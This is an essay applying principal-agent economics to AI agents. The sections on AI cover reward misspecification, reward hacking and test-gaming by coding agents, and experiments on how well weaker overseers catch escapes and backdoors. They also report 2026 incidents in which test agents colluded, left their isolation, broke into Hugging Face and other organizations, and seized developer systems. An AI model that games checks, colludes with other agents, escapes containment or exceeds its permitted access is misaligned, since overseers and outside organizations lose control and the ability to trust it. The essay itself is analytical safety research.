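In a 2008 paper, the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared homes that real estate agents sold for themselves with homes they sold for clients. An agent knows the market equally well in both cases, but keeps the whole price of their own home and only a small part of the price of a client's. Levitt and Syverson reported that the agents' own homes sold for nearly 4% more than comparable houses and stayed on the market about nine days longer.

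Suppose a house would sell for 300,000 today or for 312,000 after nine more days of showings, and the agent keeps 1.5% of the price. Waiting would earn the agent another 180. If the agent would give up 300 to avoid the extra work, he advises the client to accept today's offer. The agent is 120 better off, the client loses about 11,000 after commissions, and the buyer gets a bargain. The client's loss is nearly a hundred times the agent's gain, so a study that measured only agents' gains would miss almost all of the loss.

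The 4% may reflect better houses rather than worse advice to clients. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, first used the usual kind of estimate and found that agents in Phoenix and Atlanta sold their own homes for 3 to 4% more. The premium dissipated when the researchers added textual information about the homes to their statistical model. Agents' homes apparently had attractive features that buyers knew about but earlier researchers hadn't counted. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), reached the same conclusion.

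The loss to clients is therefore between nothing and about 4% of the price. Clients can protect themselves somewhat by refusing an offer, looking up what neighboring houses sold for, or hiring someone else.

### Physicians as patients

An obstetrician usually knows much better than the patient whether a cesarean is necessary. In the United States, obstetricians typically earn more for a cesarean than for a vaginal birth, and a woman in labor usually cannot get a second opinion. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) tested whether obstetricians take advantage of this by studying mothers who were physicians themselves.

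Johnson and Rehavi matched California birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's list of licensed physicians. Their main sample contains 582,528 first births in families where at least one parent had a college degree, and 3,286 of the mothers were physicians. In hospitals not owned by insurers, about 29% of mothers had a cesarean. After adjusting for medical risks and social background, Johnson and Rehavi found that the physicians' rate was 2.14 percentage points lower, or 7%. All of the difference came from cesareans that followed an attempt at labor, and physicians were as likely as other mothers to schedule a cesarean in advance. In Texas, with 2,619 physician mothers, the gap was 2.79 points, or 8.5%.

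The gap between physicians and other patients depended on what the physician knew. In Texas, physician mothers whose specialty was relevant to surgery or childbirth had a rate about 4 percentage points below that of other mothers. For physicians in less relevant specialties, the difference was only about 1 point. Physicians also differ from other patients in ways besides knowledge. Hospital staff may treat a colleague with special care, for example, but that would not easily explain why the gap was larger for physicians in the relevant specialties.

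Johnson and Rehavi also looked at hospitals where the incentive is reversed. About 15% of births in California take place in hospitals owned by an insurer, which bears the cost of each operation and pays nearly all its doctors a salary. Mothers who weren't physicians had a cesarean rate nearly 5 percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere. Mothers who were physicians had about the same rate in both kinds of hospital, after adjustment for risk. The doctors' incentives therefore affected the treatment of patients who couldn't judge it, in whichever direction was profitable, and made no detectable difference for patients who could.

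The loss is small as a share of what is at stake. If mothers knew what physicians know, about two fewer in a hundred would have major surgery. Mothers who were physicians had hospital charges nearly 2.6% lower than other mothers in the same hospitals. Their infection rate was 1.17 percentage points lower, and the average rate was 4.5%. As with houses, the agents gained much less than the principals lost. Johnson and Rehavi cite an estimate that a cesarean earns the doctor about $500 more, so the extra operations earn doctors about $11 per birth on average. The comparison may understate the loss, because the other mothers came from well-educated families and physicians may also receive some unnecessary care.

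### Why the doctor stops where she does

Johnson and Rehavi's model of the obstetrician helps explain what keeps the loss small. Patients who can judge their own case refuse an unnecessary operation and resent the doctor for suggesting it. The rest accept whatever she recommends. She can't tell which kind of patient she has, but she has some idea of the odds.

Write $\hat{p}$ for the chance that the patient can judge and $\pi$ for the extra profit from operating. In the simplest version, the patient's resentment grows in proportion to how clearly the operation is unnecessary. The doctor then recommends it to patients whose medical need falls short of the proper threshold by as much as

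$$\frac{(1-\hat{p})\,\pi}{2\hat{p}}$$

| Chance that the patient can judge | Shortfall in need at which the doctor still operates |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 × π |
| 10% | 4.5 × π |
| 1% | 49.5 × π |

Informed patients give uninformed ones some protection, because a doctor who recommends unnecessary surgery risks offending someone who knows better. Even a modest chance of this stops her from recommending surgery when it is most clearly unnecessary. As the chance approaches zero, the model places no limit on how much unnecessary surgery she recommends. A doctor who also cared about her patients' health would behave differently, but Johnson and Rehavi leave out this concern to keep the model simple.

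In all the markets that economists have studied this way, some customers or colleagues understand the work as well as the agent does. Physicians can judge other physicians, and specialists differ from laypeople in their training. If no person could judge an AI agent's work, the agent would be in the position of the doctor at the bottom of the table, unless other AI systems judged it. The low losses among human experts are therefore good evidence about AI agents whose work some people can still follow, but much weaker evidence about other AI agents.

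### Taxi rides in Athens

Mothers who are physicians are not a random group, but an experimenter can randomly assign how much each customer appears to know. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues did this with taxi rides, which economists class as credence goods because buyers often can't judge their quality even afterwards.

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which three men took 174 taxi rides in Athens. On each route, they set off a minute or two apart from the same place to the same destination. One gave the address in Greek. Another did the same but added that he didn't know the city. The third said this in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare rules either. Each carried a hidden satellite tracker, so the researchers could work out the length of the route and the correct fare. The men swapped roles between routes.

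| Passenger's role | Average distance, compared with the shortest ride of the three | Rides with an incorrect charge | Average fare, compared with the cheapest ride of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1.03 | 5% | 1.04 |
| Greek from elsewhere | 1.08 | 9% | 1.09 |
| Foreigner | 1.08 | 19% | 1.19 |

Taxi drivers took advantage of what each passenger didn't know. Both men who said they were strangers to the city got longer detours, but only the foreigner was much more likely to pay for invented surcharges or a night rate in the daytime. When drivers overcharged, the excess averaged €4.30, about a third of a typical fare.

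*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) covered 348 rides on 16 routes. About one in five foreigners paid too much, compared with about 5% of other passengers (Balafoutas, 2013, *Don't get taken for a ride*). The earlier version of the study had found some signs that drivers more often cheat passengers who look rich, but the published version found no apparent effect of income.

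Foreigners lost about 15% of the fare, compared with what locals paid. The loss was limited partly because the law sets fares and a driver who overcharges can lose his license. How drivers cheated fits this explanation. They took detours of at least 5% of the shortest route in 45% of rides, but overcharged in only 11%. A driver can claim that a longer route avoided a traffic jam, but he has no such excuse for charging the night rate during the day.

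Most drivers were honest even with foreigners, who probably would not have noticed being cheated. Balafoutas and colleagues mention guilt and the embarrassment of arguing with an angry passenger as possible reasons. These restraints come from the agent, not the contract, so they carry over to an AI agent only if its developers have trained it to behave as if it had them.

The experiment also shows that a principal can sometimes easily make up for knowing less than the agent. Balafoutas advises passengers to follow the route on a phone, which gives a stranger most of what a local knows. A car owner can ask the mechanic to put the replaced parts in the trunk. In both cases the customer only has to be able to check one result, without being as skilled as the driver or the mechanic.

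### Car repairs

The losses may be much larger in the market for repairs. Balafoutas and colleagues cite an estimate by the US Department of Transportation that more than half of what Americans spent on car repairs went to unnecessary work. They also cite a field experiment by Schneider, who found that garages often did too much or too little work. Schneider tested whether concern for their reputation made garages behave better, and found no effect.

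If that estimate is right, Hanson's rule of thumb would have to allow for a lost share of about half in some trades, even among ordinary human experts. But not all unnecessary repairs are dishonest. Schneider said he couldn't rule out incompetence, and a careful mechanic may replace a part early to prevent a breakdown. Balafoutas and colleagues chose taxis partly to avoid this problem, since a driver who knows the city has little innocent reason to take a longer and slower route.

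The harm done by incompetent agents supports Hanson's position. A less able mechanic replaces the wrong part and leaves the fault in place, so a customer could lose more to an incompetent mechanic than to a skilled cheat. None of these studies tests this, since none compares skilled and unskilled experts of equal honesty. The figures also leave out customers who stay away. A car owner who distrusts every garage and puts off a repair loses the repair's whole value, but that loss doesn't appear on any bill.

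### Children on the throne

Doctors and taxi drivers can be held to account by courts and licensing boards, and they have competitors. Armstrong responded to Hanson's example of a child monarch with three real child monarchs, whose advisers had much less to fear than doctors and taxi drivers do.

Edward V of England was twelve, the same age as Hanson's imaginary ruler, when his uncle and protector took the throne as Richard III in 1483. Edward disappeared, and Richard probably had him killed. Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, was ten when his chief administrator deposed him after a reign of 36 days. Armstrong's third case, the Guangxu Emperor of China, fits less well. He came to the throne as a small child but was 27 when his former regent, the Empress Dowager Cixi, put him under house arrest.

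The principal lost his kingdom, and in Edward's case probably his life, rather than some share of what he had. This left him far worse off than he would have been without a protector. The cases show that agents who know more than their principals can cause unlimited losses, at least from the principal's point of view, when nothing restrains them. They don't show that the advisers' ability caused the losses. Richard was dangerous because he was an adult with followers and a claim to the throne, and a much less able uncle in the same position might have done the same.

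A commenter under *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* objected that its examples of deposed child rulers suffer from an obvious selection bias, because they can't show how often advisers depose children. The commenter argued for comparing that rate with the rate for adult rulers. If the two rates are the same, that is some evidence that the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser does little harm. Armstrong replied that he had mentioned children mainly because Hanson had, and that he meant depositions as an example of an agency problem that economists rarely list.

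Neither of them gave the rate. The dates of birth, accession and deposition of many European monarchs are on record, so researchers can compare rulers who came to the throne as children with those who came to it as adults, but the result will depend on how they count. Suppose advisers deposed 10 of 50 child rulers and 100 of 500 adult ones, which is 20% of each group. If those who came to the throne as children reigned for 20 years on average and the others for 10, the yearly risk was 1% for the first group and 2% for the second, which favors Hanson. But if all ten were deposed while they were still minors, and the 50 child rulers spent an average of five years on the throne as minors, their risk in those years was 4% a year, twice the risk for adults. Only the 4% figure is limited to the years when the ruler understood much less than the adviser.

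Even a reliable rate would leave out much of what worries people about AI. The commenter pointed out that the adviser's absolute ability might matter as well as the gap, and that absolute ability hardly varies among human advisers. A regent has one body and a limited life, and he can't seize a kingdom without soldiers and nobles who might change sides. Richard III held the throne for only two years before a rival's army killed him. Many AI agents could run as copies of one system, and they wouldn't need to persuade followers whose interests differ from theirs. A regent who means to keep power also has to act before the child grows up, whereas people who hand work to AI agents may find the gap growing every year.

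Another reader of Armstrong's post thought the history of institutions would be more useful than the list of betrayals. People need time to build institutions that restrain their agents, and they may have less time to do so with AI than past rulers, merchants and patients had. The taxi experiment gives this some support, since a fifth of the foreigners paid too much even though the drivers faced fixed fares and licenses that a regulator could withdraw.

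### Rulers who prefer weaker ministers

Principals who fear able agents might knowingly choose less able ones. Formal models of dictators and their viziers predict that insecure rulers will do this. Researchers could test the prediction without observing a coup by comparing the competence of a ruler's appointees in secure and insecure years. They would need a measure of competence that doesn't depend on the ruler's favor, such as an official's results in an earlier post.

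Famous examples are weak evidence here for the same reason as Armstrong's list. Stalin's choice of Molotov and Atatürk's choice of İnönü fit Gehlbach's model, but Gehlbach picked them to illustrate it. A ruler who doesn't fear able ministers may also end up with mediocre ones because he owes offices to his relatives, can't recognize talent, or ignores good advice so often that capable people leave.

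If weak rulers avoid appointing able ministers, the historical record can understate how dangerous able ministers are. Suppose an able minister would overthrow a weak ruler 40% of the time and a strong ruler 10% of the time, while a mediocre minister would overthrow either one 10% of the time. If weak rulers therefore appoint only mediocre ministers, while strong rulers appoint able ones, both kinds of minister overthrow their rulers in 10% of cases. A historian who compared them would conclude that ability makes no difference, but a weak ruler who hired an able minister on that basis would quadruple his risk. Weak rulers also govern worse without able ministers, and a count of overthrown rulers leaves out that loss.

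## Experiments on AI systems of different capability

Historical cases rarely include a more able and a less able agent doing the same job for the same principal. Researchers can make that comparison with AI systems by training one system in several sizes, giving each size the same task and the same flawed instructions, and measuring what the principal gets. Few of these experiments include anything like a wage, so they test agency models in which the principal rewards a proxy more than they test the theory of agency rents.

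### Larger agents on a flawed measure

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that score well. The agents worked in simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and an Atari game. The researchers trained them on a proxy for the real objective, then scored them on the real objective, in nine combinations of simulation and proxy. To vary capability, they made the agents' networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. In some simulations they also varied the training length, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its information.

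In five of the nine combinations, performance on the real objective fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. In one example, cars merge onto a highway from a ramp. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the stopped car never finished its commute.

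This is direct evidence against Hanson's claim that smarter agents are no more problematic, all else equal, since the principal, the task and the proxy stayed the same. But in the other four combinations, growth did not cause this harm. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the real objective was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and so scored more points. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive forever without shooting.

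A principal could not have told the harmful proxies from the harmless ones by checking whether proxy and objective usually moved together, because they did in most cases, including ones where pursuing the proxy hard made the objective worse. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, welfare also rises with the proxy up to a peak.

The principal's loss also depends on what the researchers assume the principal wants. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a loss because they assumed the patient wanted to spend as little as possible on treatment, including hospital visits. A patient who cared more about health than money would have preferred the larger networks.

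They also tested whether a principal could spot a bad agent by comparing its actions with those of a small, trusted one, using detectors that made the comparison in different ways. A detector's score was the chance that it would rank a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. The best score was 88.9%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. A weak, trusted agent therefore gave the principal some protection, but not reliably.

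All these losses come from a poor proxy. The agents had no aims except their scores and kept nothing for themselves, so they earned no rent. The main comparison is between larger and smaller agents, so it doesn't show whether the principal ended up worse off than with no agent. Because the researchers wrote the flawed proxies themselves, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real designers go wrong.

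### The judge's ability and the agent's

Developers of language models usually can't write down what makes an answer good, so they train a second system, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model learns to predict which answer a person would prefer, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy and the language model is the agent, and researchers can vary the ability of each separately.

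Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, so that they could measure the true score of every answer cheaply. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. One way they optimized against a proxy was to generate *n* answers and keep the one it liked best. Write $d$ for the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would have produced without any selection. The true score then followed

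$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, the true score would peak at 2.5 when $d$ is 5, and at 10 it would be back where it started. Beyond that point, the principal would do better with no optimization at all. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it predicted the result well.

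Part of the shortfall comes from selecting answers whose proxy scores are too high by chance. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, and the noise varies as much as quality does, only half of any gain on the proxy is real. Such noise (the paper's proof covers bell-shaped noise) would shrink the gain but never reverse it. The true score fell, so the proxies must also have had faults that pushed toward worse answers.

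The proxy's ability mattered much more than the agent's, and larger reward models led to better true scores. An agent of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, because it started out better. The true scores of both agents peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy score and true score was about the same for both.

Hanson could fairly cite this result. It seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings, perhaps because the two experiments hold different things fixed. In Pan's simulations, a larger network was also better at raising its score, whereas Gao and colleagues could compare their two agents after the same amount of optimization. An agent may need both the ability to find a flaw and enough optimization pressure to exploit it. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of agent and describe this part of their work as brief.

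They found no clean rule for how the true score depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the principal learns about quality only from $M$ comparisons. Let $K$ be the limit on how far the optimized system may move from the original, which is $d^2$ in the earlier formula, and let $p$ be the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Then the gain over the original system satisfies

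$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p$ set to 1, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ. Doubling the 3.8σ ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons. An agent that searches harder raises only $K$, and once $K$ passes the other term, further searching can't raise the ceiling but can lower the actual result, as in Gao's experiments.

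Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth much more strongly than they support this exact curve.

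The researchers could find the amount of optimization that gave each of these best scores because they could see the gold score. A real principal sees only the proxy, which keeps rising after the true score has begun to fall. The experiment also chose among answers that a fixed model had already written. Aouad and colleagues leave training an agent and using human judgments to future work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which has a similar theoretical setup, concludes that an agent with a misspecified objective and enough possible outcomes will very probably cause a catastrophe.

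Larger AI judges aren't always better when they come from different developers and were trained on different data. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the judge. On average, the models picked the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. On one kind, a model of 3 billion parameters picked the good answer only 21% of the time. Principals therefore can't assume that their checks will improve just because they use larger models to do the checking.

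### Reward hacking by coding agents

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the work as intended. Newer experiments check for it in AI agents that write programs and use software tools. Automated tests often determine whether these agents have completed a task.

Several experiments find that more capable models hack less. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems, models that solved more of the problems generally hacked less, and among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable and newer ones hacked less. But OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often on problems with ambiguous instructions. The paper also cautions that its problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the hacking may only have moved to harder tasks.

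*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) supports that suspicion. Thaman gave 13 models jobs, such as processing data and speeding up programs, that could be done honestly or by a shortcut. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. Each model did only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so a model with a measured rate of zero could have a true rate of a few percent. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.5.

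The worked example suggests why capability could reduce hacking on easy tasks but not on hard ones. With a bonus of 25, the agent fakes success if the fake would work more than 40% of the time. If honest work cost the agent 5 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 60%. Greater ability makes faking less attractive by lowering the cost of honest work, but it can also make the fake more likely to work. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

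How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as its capability. Thaman compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying model but learned mostly from examples. R1-Zero exploited the tasks in 13.9% of runs and V3 in 0.6%. All of the later training differed between the two models, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap. Still, the result fits the idea that a system trained heavily on rewards comes to resemble the agent of economic theory.

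Models also cheated less when they had less opportunity. Removing the easy shortcuts cut exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the opportunity by hiding the answer to a word game in places that were harder and harder to find. Across five models and 30 runs of each combination, the models used the hidden answer less as it became harder to reach. Two of them used it in every run when it was in plain sight and never when it was any harder to find. A rational agent would behave this way if it weighed the effort of taking the shortcut, but so would an agent that merely failed to find the answer. If the models were failing to find it, more capable models would find it more often.

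Thaman's rates measure how often models exploit a task, not the agent's rent or the principal's loss. A run counts as an exploit even if its result is correct, in which case the principal may have lost only the assurance that the agent did the job properly. The rates also count a trivial shortcut the same as a disastrous one, so a lower rate does not prove a smaller loss. If a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and the principal loses 10 each time, the average loss is 1 per task. If its successor cheats on only 1%, but on work where the principal loses 200 each time, the average loss is 2 per task.

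Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the size of the loss in *SpecBench*. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked whether the features worked together, which the written instructions also required. The gap between the two pass rates shows how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work.

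Every model came close to passing all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test results was smaller for models with higher scores on a general knowledge exam, but it never disappeared. It also grew with program length, and in the worst tenth of runs it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on some over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Program length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and some long programs had small gaps.

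Suppose a better model narrows the gap by 10 points on jobs of the same size, and its users respond by giving it jobs three times as long. At 27 points per tenfold increase in length, the longer jobs add about 13 points, so the gap ends up about 3 points larger than before. Hanson can cite the improvement on jobs of the same size, while his critics can cite the effect of the longer jobs. The loss grows because the principal hands over more work than the tests can check, which is close to what Christiano described.

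Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, and some of it clearly is. One agent produced a "compiler" of 2,900 lines that had memorized the test inputs. But an agent that honestly tries and can't make the features work together creates the same gap, and a principal who trusts the visible tests loses as much in either case. The remedies differ because greater capability helps an agent that fails honestly, but may only make one that games the tests better at doing so. More attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in the worst runs it often widened as the agents kept working.

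### Overseers weaker than the system they check

These tests stay the same however capable the agent is. A principal can instead assign another AI system to watch the agent, and the outcome then depends on the difference in capability between the two. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one language model tries to deceive or escape and another tries to stop it. They rated general ability by Chatbot Arena scores, which come from people's votes on pairs of answers. The scores use the same scale as chess ratings, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

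| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success when the other side is 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as a group of five, which player is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

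The figure for debate looks best, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. A judge with 51.7% accuracy would be nearly useless as a check in the worked example. The principal would have to raise the bonus from 25 to about 735 to make careful work worthwhile for the agent. The principal would do better to offer no bonus, let the agent coast and keep 40 out of a possible 70. That loss would be large but still limited, because the agent in that example can do no harm by coasting, whereas the loss from a missed escape has no such limit.

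Engels and colleagues estimated these percentages by fitting straight lines to each model's results in each role and reading off the chance of success. They also assumed the best possible use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model vets a somewhat stronger one, which then vets one stronger still.

Nesting helps only when the task favors the overseer. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill to both sides, and the agent is 400 points more able than the overseer. If the task favors neither side, the overseer succeeds 9% of the time. Adding a system halfway between them in ability makes each step succeed 24% of the time, but both steps succeed only 6% of the time. If the task instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two, and slightly less with three than with two. These figures assume that a system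 that passes its check will then be a faithful overseer. If it isn't, it might join forces with the agent it oversees, as the two guards might against the estate's owner.

When the overseer and its opponent are equally able, oversight can get easier as models improve. In Debate and Wargames, more able overseers did better, while more able opponents gained little or nothing. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from ability than overseers did, mainly because they wrote more changes that worked, not because working changes became harder to notice. An overseer still has poor odds against an opponent 400 points stronger.

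These experiments measure how well the principal can see what the agent does, which contract models take as given. They don't measure rents or losses. The AI models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and they did so in simple games. Engels and colleagues note that playing an escape game is very different from actually escaping.

### Do language models respond to incentives?

Agency theory assumes that an agent compares what it would get from each action and picks the one that gives it the most. Whether a language model does anything like this is a separate question from how capable it is.

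Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 960 runs of a shopping task. In half of the runs, they prompted the model to serve a customer's best interests but also described it as deeply committed to Shell Oil and its profits. The customer wanted an electric car if possible, and the model could buy a Tesla or a gasoline-powered Porsche. They also required the model to explain its choice and told it who would read the explanation. The table combines the paper's results for two randomness settings and leaves out runs without a recorded choice.

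| Who would read the explanation | GPT-3.5 bought the gasoline car | GPT-4 bought the gasoline car |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and the customer | 71% | 100% |
| Shell only | 66% | 100% |
| Customer only | 0% | 100% |
| Nobody | 5% | 88% |

GPT-3.5 favored Shell only when Shell would read its explanation, a little like the agent in a contract model, which serves whoever can observe it. GPT-4 followed the values in its prompt almost regardless of the audience. In the other half of the runs, the prompt included an instruction to follow OpenAI's ethical guidelines, and a customer asked for a Nazi propaganda film but would accept a romantic comedy. Both models chose the comedy every time.

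Phelps and Ranson think GPT-3.5's flexibility might be a safety advantage, since rules that require openness could then improve its conduct. But an agent that serves the customer only when the company can't observe it will also serve the company when its actions are hidden from the customer. GPT-4 is more predictable, which helps whoever writes the prompt and not necessarily the customer. The experiment offered no payment and made no option more work than another, so it doesn't measure rents or losses from a poor proxy. It shows which principal's interests an agent favors when it has two. Because it tested only two models, it also can't separate the effect of capability from differences in how OpenAI trained them.

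Su's theory explains why promising a model a bonus and continued employment made no detectable difference. An incentive works only if it changes what the agent can do or what it gets, and a model that can't spend or keep a bonus has no reason to work for one. The extra resources that did help raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. At that price, even guaranteed success lowers the cost per completed task only if the ordinary setup succeeds less than 1/4.8, or 21%, of the time. Su therefore treats the extra spending as a way to buy reliability, and it is not evidence that the agents tried harder.

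Incentives work differently during training. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards of a solver and an auditor while training them, the solver gave fewer plausible but wrong answers. A language model's training reward is thus closer to a contract than anything in its prompt is, but training happens before the user delegates a task, and by then the model's responses to incentives are mostly fixed. This weakens predictions about AI agents that assume they will bargain for more whenever they can. It also weakens the hope that users could control a badly trained agent by paying it well.

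To measure an agency rent, an experiment would need a model that values something it can keep. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a suitable setting. One AI agent assigns parts of a job to others, but it doesn't see everything they have read, can't interpret their internal workings and may never see their reasoning. A researcher could first let the supervisor see everything, to establish the first best, and then hide the sub-agents' work and find the smallest payment in computing power that still produced careful results. Repeating this with more capable sub-agents under the same supervisor would show whether the rent grows with the gap in ability. But the sub-agents would first have to be trained to value computing power, and the result would depend partly on how much they had learned to value it.

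## What AI agents in use and under test have done

In the controlled experiments, researchers wrote the flawed instructions themselves or told the models to misbehave. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems without anyone intending it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, disclosed such cases in July, all of which happened during tests of the agents' hacking ability. The events of 2026 bear on the usual assumptions of contract models, that a principal knows what its agent can do and can trust its measure of the result. They also bear on Carlier and Davidson's added assumption that people would stop using AI agents they couldn't hold to terms.

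### The break-in at Hugging Face

In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an AI agent must turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI left out the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the models' full ability. It tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and told each one to use only the specified weakness.

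Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) counts 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. The worked example predicts this, because an agent that cannot succeed honestly gains from any chance that faking success will work.

Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI,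 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got the answers, but it did not. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

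Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Other agents recruited them, choosing ones with little of their budget left. In a standard model with several agents, each cares only about its own pay, but these agents behaved more like the two copies in the earlier example, which share a goal. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model. OpenAI thinks their cooperation came from training in which working with other agents had helped them.

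### What OpenAI knew beforehand

In Garrett's example, the principal has never thought of the harmful action. OpenAI was in that position only at first.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the server asking other agents for a file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet use |
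| 27 June | Some probed the internal network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their activity brought the server down | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Found a new way to leave messages and reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
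| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | Followed up an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

Some people at OpenAI knew about the messages between agents weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents, who could have stopped the tests, did not understand in early July what the messages meant. Agency models leave out this difference because they treat the principal as a single party that either knows about an action or doesn't.

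OpenAI blocked the paths the agents had used, but the agents found others within two days of the tests resuming. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of regular intervention works only if people can keep pace with the agent. Inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

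OpenAI had also been rewarding this conduct unintentionally. When it reviewed its training records, it found that the research model had probed beyond its permitted bounds more often as one training run went on. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to give a post a particular time stamp, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it can't ensure at this scale that every task has an intended solution.

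### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model broke into a real organization's systems, and three organizations were affected in total.

Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It didn't know that a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left a connection open, so it was wrong about what its agents could do. The agents were supposed to break into a fictional target, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

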